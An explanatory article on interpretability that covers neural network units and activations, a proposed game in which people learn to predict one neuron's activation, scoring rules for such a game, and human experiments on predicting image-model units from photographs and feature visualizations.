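# Training people to predict what activates a neural network unit

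## Units, activations and what it means to simulate a model

Training people to predict unit activations is a proposed way of understanding artificial neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind image classifiers, chatbots and most other current AI systems. A person looks at an input, guesses how strongly one unit, a small component of the network, responds to it, sees the true value, and repeats this until the guesses are good. The proposal belongs to interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute. The field exists because engineers write only the training procedure, which then sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers on which the network's behaviour depends. Anyone with a copy of the network can read its weights, but they alone give almost no idea of how the network will treat a photograph of a dog.

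### From an input to a number

A network consists of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before and passes a new list on. A unit is one component of a network whose response to an input is a single number, and that number is the unit's activation. The simplest kind of unit is a neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight of its own, adds up the products (mathematicians call this sum a dot product) and puts the result through a fixed activation function f:

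activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the incoming numbers and the w's are the neuron's weights. Most networks also add a constant to the sum, but the example below leaves out the constant. A common choice of f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

*Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes (Feucht and Bau, 2024), includes an example of a toy layer with three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The sum is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the activation is 0.666. Another neuron has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is −3.018, which is negative, so ReLU sets the activation to 0.

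Most of the first neuron's activation comes from the third input. Setting that input to zero lowers the activation to 0.06, while removing the second input barely changes it. Someone could find this out by trying inputs and watching the result, without seeing the weights. Real neurons are harder. The last step is as simple as in the toy case, but the incoming numbers are themselves the outputs of hundreds or thousands of other neurons, which depend in turn on earlier layers, all the way back to the photograph or the text.

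A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers that encodes the token and what came before it. A neuron takes the dot product of that list with its own weights and applies the activation function, often a smoother version of ReLU. The neuron therefore has one activation per token, so someone predicting its activations on a passage of twenty tokens has to predict twenty numbers.

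In a convolutional image model, a filter, which is a small set of weights, slides across the image and produces a number at every position. The resulting grid is called a feature map, or channel. Experimenters average the grid to get one number per image, as in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) and *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). The average doesn't show how the activation is spread across the grid. A four-position grid with the values 4, 0, 0, 0 and another with 1, 1, 1, 1 both average to 1, so a person predicting the activation has to consider both how strongly the pattern appears and how much of the image it fills. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole filter a neuron, while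 others use that word for a single position in the map. "Unit" covers both a language-model neuron and an averaged channel.

### Finding out what a unit responds to

The obvious way to find out what activates a unit is to run a large dataset through the network, record the unit's activation on every item and look at the items with the highest activations. These are the unit's most-activating examples, which are photographs for an image unit and snippets of text for a language-model neuron. One of their faults is that they can be ambiguous. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit sensitive to feathers. Its most-activating photographs would probably show birds, and a viewer would struggle to tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the blue sky behind them.

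Feature visualization tries to get round this by making an image from scratch. The procedure starts with random noise, calculates how a slight change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats. Zimmermann and colleagues ran at least 2,500 such steps for each visualization. Without constraints, the process tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable, so practitioners add constraints, such as shifting or rotating the image slightly between steps. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows that a single optimised image can mislead. For one unit in the image classifier GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the image seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. When Olah and colleagues generated several images at once and rewarded them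 for differing from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture became the better guess. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. Someone who had learned "dog heads" from the first image would have predicted too low an activation for the spoon. The method works poorly on text because tokens, unlike pixels, can't change by tiny amounts.

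Units that respond to several unrelated kinds of input are called polysemantic. The standard example, discussed in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), is a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property common to all three and concluded that there was none. They explain such units by superposition, in which the network spreads a feature such as "car" across several neurons that mainly detect other things. This saves neurons and causes little confusion as long as cars and those other things seldom appear together. Language models have polysemantic units too. The Alignment Forum essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons in a small language model seemed to respond to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. A person learning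 to predict a polysemantic unit would have to learn several separate rules without knowing how many remained.

Dictionary features are an attempt to find cleaner units than neurons. A weighted combination of neurons, which Olah and colleagues call a direction, also gives a number for each input. In the toy layer above, for example, one could add half the first neuron's activation to half the second's. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, the dictionary. Each entry in the list is a dictionary feature, and its activation is the amount of that direction used in the sum for a given input. Researchers hope that car fronts will get one entry and cat faces another. There is some reason to expect this, because the same essay reports that Gurnee and colleagues, in 2023, could recover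 concepts cleanly from small combinations of neurons that were individually polysemantic.

### Simulation and simulatability

Simulating a unit or a model means predicting its output for an input without running it. A person or another model can do this. The literature uses "simulatability", the degree to which this succeeds, in two senses that set very different standards.

The stricter sense comes from Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He suggests that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to a few orders of magnitude. The toy neuron meets this standard, since it takes three multiplications. GoogLeNet has 6.8 million parameters. At one multiplication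 a second, using each parameter only once would take about 79 days of nonstop work, and a convolutional network uses most of its weights again at every position in the image. Because the standard depends on a model's size rather than its type, Lipton does not call linear models or decision trees inherently interpretable. A big enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also separates the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction, because a decision tree may have many nodes while any single input passes through only a few. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this sense to classify models.

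In the other sense, a person simulates a model if they give the right answer, however they arrive at it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tests of this kind. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation of the model, and must predict the model's output. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even when the model is wrong, so if a classifier labels a muffin "dog", the person should answer "dog". In counterfactual simulation, the person receives an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a specified different output.

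That second test later changed. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) edited the inputs and asked people only to predict the new output, reasoning that this scales better than collecting people's own creative edits. "Counterfactual simulation" now often means predicting the effect of a change, as it does in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). There a predictor sees a model's answer to one question and has to predict its answer to a different question about the same text, first without an explanation and then with one. Any gain in accuracy counts in the explanation's favour. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) formalises the person's mental model as a function h that assigns to each new input x′ either a guess at the model's output or a special value meaning "cannot tell". The special value distinguishes declining to guess from guessing wrongly, which is a different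 problem.

Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, so memorising past examples is not enough. They also take successful prediction as a sign that the person understands why the model behaves as it does. This second claim is stronger, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) takes a more cautious view, treating prediction as one of several abilities that make up understanding.

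Both senses apply to a single unit, with the activation in place of the model's output. A person who practises guessing a unit's activations is trying to simulate the unit only in the second sense, without using the weights.

### Recognising, predicting and stating

Studies use different tests to measure how well people or machines understand a unit, and good results on one kind of test are weaker evidence of good results on the others than one might expect.

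Most experiments with people and image units have tested recognition. In a trial run by Borowski and colleagues, the participant sees reference images that characterise the unit, up to nine that activate it most on one side of the screen and, in most versions, as many that activate it least on the other. Between them are two new query images. The participant picks the one that activates the unit more, and then learns whether the choice was right. This is a two-choice task, in which blind guessing gives 50%. Borowski and colleagues describe it as forward simulation, which is fair in a loose sense, although the participant never has to say how large either activation is. (The "binary forced choice" in Doshi-Velez and Kim's list of tests is something else. It asks people which of two explanations is better.)

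How much a correct choice shows about someone's understanding depends on the pair of inputs. Suppose someone has the half-correct idea that the toy neuron simply outputs its third input. Shown (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), they correctly pick the first, which has an activation of 0.666 against 0.398 for the second. If the second input is replaced with (0.9, 0.4, 0.5), they still pick the first, but they are now wrong because the second has an activation of 0.803.

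Predicting the activation as a number is harder than the two-choice task. Anyone who can do it accurately can also pick the right image by comparing two predictions, but a person who always picks the right image may not know whether the unit's activation is 0.5 or 50. The numerical guesses can be scored in more than one way. Correlation measures how closely a simulator's guesses rise and fall with the true activations, so guesses that are all exactly double the true values would still get a perfect score.

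A unit explanation is a short text, such as "fur texture", that describes what a unit responds to. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a method for producing these explanations in which a language model is given tokens and a neuron's activations on them, then summarizes what the neuron responds to. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain neurons in the much older GPT-2 this way. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of the same title that the explanations are imperfect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) strictly tested some of them, treating each as a claim that the neuron activates on all text that refers to a certain concept and on no other text. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates.

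A description of a unit can be true but too vague to predict its activations. "Responds to the third input" is true of the toy neuron but gives the wrong answer for the harder pair. "Adds the third input to a third of the first" gives 0.667 and 0.8 for that pair, almost exactly the true values. A person might also learn through practice to guess a unit's activations closely without being able to describe what they had learned. A game that scores only the numerical guesses would not distinguish this person from someone who could describe it.

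## The proposal: a game of guessing one neuron's activation

The idea for a game like this comes from a short forum post, which its author calls off-the-cuff and perhaps nothing new. In imitation learning, an AI system learns to copy what a person does. The post proposes "reverse imitation", in which a person tries to copy the AI, hoping to learn how it thinks and what it knows. Copying a whole system is probably very hard, so the author suggests copying a very small part, such as one neuron or a few, and calls this "narrow reverse imitation". The post gives the rules of the game and a list of extensions, but doesn't report any trial with players.

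### How a round works

The neuron stays the same throughout the game, and each guess earns a score based on how close it was to the true activation.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, found a neuron that would make a good puzzle. It is in a one-layer language model and activates on the word "the" after "love", in what look like comments on arts-and-crafts blogs. A player would mostly see activations near zero, even on "the", until a comment praising somebody's knitting produced a high one. The player might then guess high for every "love the", and be wrong about a film review or a letter if the neuron really doesn't activate on the phrase outside such comments. After enough of these corrections, the player would start to base guesses on the kind of website as well as the words.

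The post leaves several design choices open. With a language model, the screen would have to mark the token whose activation the player should guess. The player could ignore everything after that token, because GPT-style models compute each activation only from the text up to that point. The post also doesn't specify how to choose the inputs or how to score how close a guess is, and both matter a lot.

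### The case for playing

The author favors the game mainly because it takes less effort than most interpretability research, which the author sees as inventing clever algorithms for looking inside networks. Inventing those algorithms takes a lot of thought and new code, and guessing takes much less of both. A player only has to care about the next guess, so once the game exists, many people could play it with little preparation.

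Another advantage of the game, which the post leaves implicit, is that it immediately shows players how far off each guess was. Written explanations leave more room to excuse a failure, because someone has to work out what each one predicts. In the word-association game on the website Neuronpedia, for example, players write explanations or vote for them.

### From one neuron to many

The author hopes players could start with one neuron, move to a connected one, and gradually learn to imitate a larger piece of the network. This has some logic, because a neuron's activation is part of the input to neurons in later layers. Someone who can already predict several of the neurons feeding into a new one knows part of what determines its activation. If researchers could automatically find modules (groups of neurons that do a job together), or train networks with obvious ones, players could focus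 on one module at a time.

Another extension gives the player more information, which might include the activations of nearby neurons, or only of those upstream (earlier in the computation) or downstream (later in it). Easier levels would show more and harder levels less. With enough information, the game becomes a search for the neuron's weights, as the author acknowledges and accepts. Suppose the player can see all three numbers coming into the toy neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The input (1, 0, 0) gives an activation of 0.34, which is the first weight, and (0, 0, 1) gives 1.01, which is the third. The input (0, 1, 0) gives 0 because ReLU replaces negative values with 0, but (0, 1, 1) gives 0.99, so the second weight must be −0.02. A real neuron can have thousands of incoming numbers, in which case a computer should do the algebra or read the weights from the file. The levels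 worth a person's time are those that give a few clues and leave something to guess.

Players could also predict linear probes instead of neurons. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers train on labelled examples to detect a property, such as whether a passage is Python code. A player who knows the property starts with a rough idea of when the probe will activate, and can concentrate on the cases where the probe doesn't match the property. The drawback is that researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. Nanda prefers exploring neurons to checking for expected features, partly because exploring lets researchers be surprised by what they find.

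To handle polysemantic neurons, the author suggests either training a network with fewer of them or using small probes to separate their meanings, then having people predict the results. Dictionary features are another attempt to separate such meanings.

The remaining extensions use the records of play to find out which neurons people learn easily. Researchers could compare networks trained on different tasks or data, or with different architectures and training algorithms, to see which choices produce neurons that people can imitate. They could also compare automated methods of finding interesting neurons by checking whether players enjoy the neurons each method selects, find them interesting or learn to predict them. Using the records this way may be the most original part of the proposal. It would make the game useful even when players fail, provided the scoring rule produces scores that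 reflect how hard a neuron is to learn.

### Guessing compared with testing a hypothesis

The author mentions finding a post by Nanda that has basically the same idea and points to tools for trying it. Nanda's list of open problems about the features that language models learn fits this description well, although several other posts in the same series could also be the one. The list appeared on 19 January 2023, according to LessWrong's index of posts on *Interpretability (ML & AI)*. In it, Nanda recommends Neuroscope, a website he built that shows the 20 texts that most activate each neuron in a range of language models. An interactive version lets people type in their own text and see how a chosen neuron responds.

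Nanda's procedure is to look for a pattern in the most-activating texts, form a hypothesis and then try to falsify it. He warns that it is very easy to be wrong. A hypothesis can be too broad, as when someone thinks a neuron responds to cutlery but it responds only to forks. It can also be too narrow. If most of the fiction in the dataset is romance, someone might think a neuron responds to romance novels when it responds to fiction in general. He recommends trying a wide range of inputs, including some that should activate the neuron if the hypothesis is right and some that shouldn't.

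Nanda also suggests editing a text that activates the neuron, by deleting words, replacing them with synonyms, swapping single tokens for random ones or cutting off the beginning. Even sensible-looking tests can miss something. In one of his examples, a model splits "Eiffel Tower" into the tokens "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower", and a neuron activates on "Tower". Deleting "Eiffel" stops the activation, and deleting everything before "Eiffel" makes no difference, so the researcher concludes that the neuron detects the Eiffel Tower. But the neuron might depend only on "E", "iff" and "Tower", and not on "el". Only a test that replaces "el" alone would reveal this. Nanda calls the example somewhat contrived and says it may be reasonable not to care about the difference, but similar subtleties can hide bigger mistakes.

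The investigator chooses the inputs in Nanda's version but not in the game. Choosing is more efficient for someone with a good hypothesis, who can test spoons and knives directly, but it also lets investigators avoid awkward cases without noticing. The game prevents this and makes the player commit to a number before seeing the answer, but a spoon may take a very long time to appear. A sensible design would probably combine the two, giving players a stream of inputs they can't control and an occasional chance to write their own. The game described in the post doesn't involve stating a hypothesis, so players could also rely entirely on intuition.

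### What the score rewards

The fork neuron can illustrate what different scoring rules do. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 inputs, its activation is 5 on 10 inputs about forks and 0 on the other 990. Ten of those 990 are about knives and spoons.

A natural measure of closeness is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the guess and the true activation, averaged over all the inputs. A player who has learned nothing and always guesses 0 is wrong by 5 on the 10 fork inputs, so the error is 10 × 25 / 1,000 = 0.25. A player with the cutlery hypothesis guesses 5 on all 20 cutlery inputs, which is right for every fork but wrong by 5 on the 10 knives and spoons. This player's error is also 0.25, so the player gets no credit for having found the forks.

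The correlation score does. Writing g for the guesses and t for the true activations, it is

r = (mean of g×t − mean of g × mean of t) / (standard deviation of g × standard deviation of t)

The true activations average 50 / 1,000 = 0.05, and the cutlery player's guesses average 100 / 1,000 = 0.1. The product g×t is 25 on the 10 fork inputs and 0 everywhere else, so its mean is 0.25. The numerator is therefore 0.25 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.245. The standard deviation is the square root of the difference between the mean square and the squared mean, which is √(0.25 − 0.0025) ≈ 0.497 for the true activations and √(0.5 − 0.01) = 0.7 for the guesses. The correlation is 0.245 / (0.497 × 0.7) ≈ 0.70. If a player always guesses 0, the standard deviation of the guesses is zero and the correlation is undefined, though a game could reasonably score this as 0.

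Squared error does have an advantage, which is that it rewards players for knowing how unsure they should be. Part of the cutlery player's mistake was overconfidence. Only half the cutlery inputs activate the neuron, so a player who couldn't narrow it down further would do best to guess 2.5 for each. That would halve the error, to 20 × 6.25 / 1,000 = 0.125. The correlation would still be 0.70, because it rewards players for putting the high guesses in the right places, regardless of the scale of the guesses.

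The two rules also score Nanda's two kinds of mistake differently. Suppose a player thinks the neuron responds only to forks in recipes, and guesses 5 on five of the fork inputs and 0 on everything else. These guesses give an error of 0.125 and a correlation of about 0.71.

| Player's guesses | Mean squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 on everything | 0.25 | undefined |
| 5 on all cutlery | 0.25 | 0.70 |
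| 2.5 on all cutlery | 0.125 | 0.70 |
| 5 on half the forks | 0.125 | 0.71 |
| 5 on all forks and nothing else | 0 | 1 |

The overly broad and overly narrow hypotheses have almost the same correlation here. The narrow one has a lower squared error, so players trying to score well would learn to guess low unless they were fairly sure.

The post describes a score for each guess, but correlation can only be calculated over a set of guesses. Even over a set, it can be undefined when activations are rare. In a session of 100 random inputs, the fork neuron has roughly a one in three chance of never activating, which would leave the correlation undefined. The game could show the size of the error after each guess and the correlation at the end of a long session.

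The game could also show activating inputs more often, but this can inflate the player's score. In a session with all 10 fork inputs and 10 others picked at random from the remaining 990, about nine times in ten none of the others will involve a knife or a spoon, and the cutlery player will get a perfect score. To catch the mistake, the game needs near misses, which Nanda tells investigators to look for.

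The gameplay data needs similar care. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on only one input in 1,000, someone who always guesses 0 gets an error of 0.025, a tenth of the error for the fork neuron. Ranking neurons by raw error would make this one look much easier to learn, even if nobody had learned anything about it. Comparing each player's error with that of the best constant guess for the same neuron would mostly fix this.

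### What the proposal assumes

The game works only if people can learn to predict a neuron's activation from feedback. Some neurons may not respond to any pattern that a person could see in the input. Nanda speculates that certain neurons in language models clear out information that later layers no longer need, and the activation of such a neuron might have little to do with any recognisable topic or phrase. Even a neuron that adds up just two properties can be confusing, because the player sees only the total. If both properties vary by degree, a moderate amount of each can produce the same activation as a lot of one and none of the other.

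Players' skill must also carry over to inputs unlike the ones they practised on. Nanda describes a neuron in BERT, an older language model, whose most-activating examples seemed to show one clear theme within each dataset, but a different theme from one dataset to the next. In trivia questions the theme was song lyrics, on Wikipedia it was historical events and sentences beginning with dates, and in books it was taking objects out of containers. A player who trained on Wikipedia could learn to predict this neuron very well there and then fail on books. Fresh inputs from Wikipedia wouldn't expose the problem, so a fair test would need text from other sources.

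The plan to spread through the network also assumes that learning one unit helps with the next. Players might get better at the task in general, and knowing the upstream neurons should help somewhat. But small errors can grow from one neuron to the next. If a downstream neuron responds to the difference between two activations, 5.0 and 4.8, its input is 0.2. A player who guesses 5.2 and 4.7, both good guesses, will expect 0.5. Neurons that share a feature may also be in different layers, so the next connected neuron isn't always the next part of the same computation.

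Finally, the author's larger aim requires players to learn what the model is doing as they get better at guessing. A neuron's activation is only half of its role, because its outgoing weights determine how that activation affects the rest of the network. Nanda's example is a neuron that detects the phrase "ice cream" and makes "sundae", "parlour" and "cone" more likely as the next word. A player could predict that neuron's activation perfectly without learning that it makes those words more likely.

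## Experiments in which people choose the image that activates a unit

The game assumes that people can become good at predicting a unit's activation. The closest tests of this with image models are three studies published between 2020 and 2023 by a group based mainly in Tübingen, Germany. Their basic task was the two-choice one with reference images described earlier. Participants didn't guess a number or practise at length on one unit, so the results show roughly how well a player would do at first, but not how much they would improve with practice.

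### How a trial works

Borowski and colleagues built their trials from GoogLeNet and 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. For each unit, they ranked the photographs from highest to lowest average activation. All the photographs in the trials came from the two ends of this ranking. The query image with the high activation ranked between 91st and 110th, within the top 0.22%, and the one with the low activation was among the last 20.

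The participant sat in a darkened room, 60 cm from the screen, with their chin on a rest. In the standard layout, nine high-activation reference images were on one side of the two query images and nine low-activation ones were on the other. The participant clicked 1, 2 or 3 under a query image to record both their choice and their confidence, with 3 meaning very confident. There was no time limit. After the click, a green box appeared around the correct image.

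A trial for a unit that responds to dog fur would probably be easy. One side might show nine shaggy dogs and the other nine smooth metal objects, with a spaniel and a saucepan in the middle. Participants didn't need to know what a unit was, because the researchers told people without a technical background that a "computer program" had some favorite images, and asked which of the two middle images would also be a favorite.

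The researchers made the task easy to find out the most that reference images could help people. They also included trials with an obvious answer, in which one query image was a copy of a reference image, to check that participants were paying attention. In the first experiment, participants got 178 of these 180 trials right.

### Photographs and synthetic images

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment. The researchers picked 36 units at random from across the network and another nine by hand because they looked interpretable. Each person judged all 45 units with photographs as reference images, with feature visualizations, and with no reference images.

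Participants chose the correct image 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% of the time when they were feature visualizations. Without reference images, they were right close to 50% of the time, so the query images alone were almost no help. Participants were also more confident with photographs than with feature visualizations, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

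The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and didn't expect them to help people more than the synthetic images did. One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage, since the query images were also photographs from the ends of the same ranking. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to understand how units behave on natural images, and that supporters of feature visualization claim it shows more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If it does, it should have helped here. The synthetic images may have done worse partly because they activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so they show what the unit does in a state that ordinary images never produce. Stopping the optimization early, when the activation matched that of the photographs, didn't help. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly looked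 like anything.

A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, varied the number of reference images. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the main comparison with 260 crowd workers (people paid to do small online jobs) in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

| Participants | Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with feature visualizations |
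|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts in the laboratory | nine high, nine low | 92% | 82% |
| 23 experts and lay people in the laboratory | nine high, nine low | 91% | 72% |
| The same 23 people | one high | 73% | about 65% |
| 260 crowd workers online | nine high, nine low | 84% | 65% |

Photographs were more useful in every comparison, but a single photograph was much less useful than a full set. This makes sense if the main difficulty is ambiguity, as with the bird photographs for the feather unit, because additional photographs can rule out some possibilities.

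Lucky guesses make all these numbers look better than they are. Suppose that a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses blindly in the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 92% means that the participant knew the answer 84% of the time. An accuracy of 82% corresponds to 64%, and 73% to 46%. Participants often act on a hunch rather than knowing the answer or guessing blindly, so these figures correct only roughly for guessing.

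### Experts, lay people and difficult units

The second experiment compared ten experts with 13 lay people. The researchers had expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage. Splitting the experts by how well they knew feature visualization didn't reveal a consistent pattern. Among people who knew the method best, accuracy with synthetic images was lower in the first experiment and higher in the second. Some of these groups contained only one person.

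This is encouraging for a game that needs many players, but the task mostly requires careful looking. Experts might have a bigger advantage at guessing numbers, because they know, for example, how averaging over a feature map affects the result.

Hand-picked units were only slightly easier than random ones. The difference wasn't significant for photographs or synthetic images separately, but it was when the researchers combined the two (p = 0.035). Individual units differed much more. For some units, all ten participants chose correctly with both kinds of reference image, and these units tended to respond to clear object parts or shapes. The hardest units had very varied reference images, or seemed to respond to something with no ordinary name. For one of them, four of the ten participants were right with synthetic images and nine with photographs. For another, it was the other way round.

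Borowski and colleagues also admit that they were often surprised when people found the correct image, and that they don't know how people did it. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, and others may have come from similarities that people can see but can't describe.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

As with the toy neuron, people can choose correctly in the basic task even if they are wrong about what a unit responds to. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, its most-activating photographs will show whole dogs, so someone who thinks it responds to dogs in general will nearly always pick the right query image.

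Zimmermann and colleagues designed the main experiment in their 2021 study to distinguish between such ideas. The participant saw a photograph that strongly activated the unit and, below it, two copies, each with a plain square over a different part. The participant had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The square was 40% as wide as the image, so it hid 16% of the area. The researchers tried all possible positions and used the one that left the activation highest and the one that left it lowest.

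Both copies show the same dog, so recognising it is no longer enough. The participant has to work out which part of the dog the activation depends on, which is why the researchers describe the task as a test of causal understanding. Someone who has noticed only that eyes and faces go together can predict a unit's activation when both are visible, but has no basis for predicting it when a square hides the eyes and leaves the rest of the face. Feature visualization should help people with this task if it separates features that usually appear together in photographs.

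The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and based their results on 50 people in each of five conditions. One group saw nine feature visualizations, another saw nine photographs, and a third saw a mixture of the two. A fourth group saw photographs that were blurred except for the patch that mattered most to the unit, which comes close to showing people the answer. The last group saw no reference images. Each person did one trial for each of 18 GoogLeNet units.

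People were right 60% of the time without reference images, and between 66% and 68% of the time with any of the four kinds. The differences between the four kinds, including the blurred photographs, were well within the margin of error.

People without reference images scored 60% in this task, compared with close to 50% in the basic task. Covering part of an image gives people something to reason about even when they know nothing about the unit. The network learned to classify objects, so hiding the main object is likely to matter more than hiding a patch of sky. Zimmermann and colleagues tested several simple rules for choosing between the copies. Choosing the copy in which the square covered less of the main object was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy in which it covered the plainer area. Two other rules, one based on the centre of the image and one on a model of where people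 tend to look, did less well.

The rule about the main object may be right more than 63% of the time. Three of the researchers judged where the main object was, but about a third of the trials had no clear answer, so they replaced uncertain judgments with random choices. When they combined the three sets of judgments by majority vote, the rule was right 70% of the time. That figure can't be compared fairly with individual participants' scores, because it pools three people's judgments. Still, a rule that ignores the unit completely did at least as well as people who had seen nine examples of what activates it.

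The low scores don't seem to be due to careless participants. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, did every trial themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers. Accuracy varied a lot between units. People did worse than chance on one unit, and one of the easiest units seemed to respond to something yellow and black. People also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the unit's activation.

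One limit of the test is that a square of fixed size often hides several things at once. Another is that someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes might still fail a trial in which both squares miss the eyes.

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) used a similar task to test MACO, a new way of making feature visualizations. An image can be described as a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine, each with a strength and a position. MACO fixes the strengths at their average in natural photographs and optimizes only the positions. This keeps out the fine-grained noise that spoils visualizations of newer networks.

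The researchers recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. The older visualizations were not significantly better than having no reference images. The two versions of MACO multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2 and 2.5. Doubling the odds would take someone from 60% correct to 75%. People found a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, harder to predict than the two convolutional networks in the study.

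These units were in the output layer, where each one stands for a class such as "peacock" or "broccoli", so they should be much easier to understand than most units inside a network. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as in the 2021 study, and participants who saw no reference images were still right 83% of the time. One of the squares often covered only background, which made the answer obvious, so a high score did not show that people understood the unit. For the main experiment, the researchers moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

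### Larger models

GoogLeNet dates from 2014 and might be unusually hard or easy to understand. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the basic task with nine image models. GoogLeNet was the smallest, and the largest, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million parameters, about 13 times as many as GoogLeNet. Most had trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, but two had first trained on 400 million images.

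There were reasons to expect larger models to do better. A model with more units does not have to represent as many features with each one. Models trained on more data also make decisions that are more like people's, which could mean they rely on features people recognise.

More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks. Thirty people judged each unit. When the reference images were photographs, people were about 80% accurate for all nine models. Their accuracy was slightly lower for ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformers than for GoogLeNet, and most of the differences between models weren't significant. Feature visualizations again helped less than photographs for every model on which the researchers tested them. They helped more with a version of the ResNet-50 network trained to resist adversarial examples (images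 with tiny changes designed to fool a network), but still less than photographs did.

Although the averages are similar, units in the same model differ greatly in how accurately people predict them. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for ways to tell in advance which units people can learn. They thought a unit might be easier if its activation was concentrated in one part of the image, or if it rarely activated at all, but neither property usefully predicted accuracy. A unit's depth in the network didn't help much either, except that in the two models trained on 400 million images, people did better with later layers than with early ones. The researchers published the responses partly so that others could build automatic measures of how interpretable a unit is.

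### Less extreme images

An accuracy of 80% applies only to the easiest pairs of images. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and on a version of it trained on the larger dataset, using query images closer to the middle of the ranking but still taking the reference images from the extremes. In the easiest trials, the high query image was at the 99th percentile, meaning that 1% of images activated the unit more. In harder trials, it was at the 95th or 85th. The low query image moved towards the middle in the same way.

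Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and continued to fall as the images became less extreme. Accuracy with feature visualizations was close to 50% at the 99th percentile, and the researchers didn't test them at lower percentiles. Units that people found easy in the original task often became difficult, and the size of the drop depended little on how easy a unit had been.

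The first step, to the 99th percentile, is quite large in terms of rank, although the researchers describe it as a small change. The original query images were roughly in the top 200 of about a million, or the top 0.02%. An image at the 99th percentile has about 10,000 others above it.

The fall also has a fairly innocent explanation. Suppose that a participant forms an impression of each image's activation, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is s. If the true activations differ by d, the chance of choosing correctly is

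accuracy = Φ(d / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and the √2 is there because both impressions contain errors. With s = 1, a difference of 2 gives an accuracy of 92%. A difference of 1 gives 76%, and a difference of 0.5 gives 64%. The participant understands the unit equally well in all three cases, and only the pairs have become harder.

So the lower scores suggest that people's errors are large compared with the differences between ordinary images, which would make it hard to guess numbers accurately. The scores don't prove that people's ideas about a unit fail away from the extremes. The game could measure the errors directly, since each guess shows how far off the player is.

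Another possibility is that less extreme images activate a unit for different reasons than the reference images do, which would make the reference images poor preparation for the harder trials. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because the activations of 15 randomly chosen units had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate bump near the top that might indicate a second kind of behaviour. This is weak evidence, partly because the units came from GoogLeNet, while the harder trials used the two versions of ResNet-50. Also, a unit that responds strongly to cats and moderately to cars could still have a smooth distribution, because pictures of cats and cars vary so much in how strongly they activate it.

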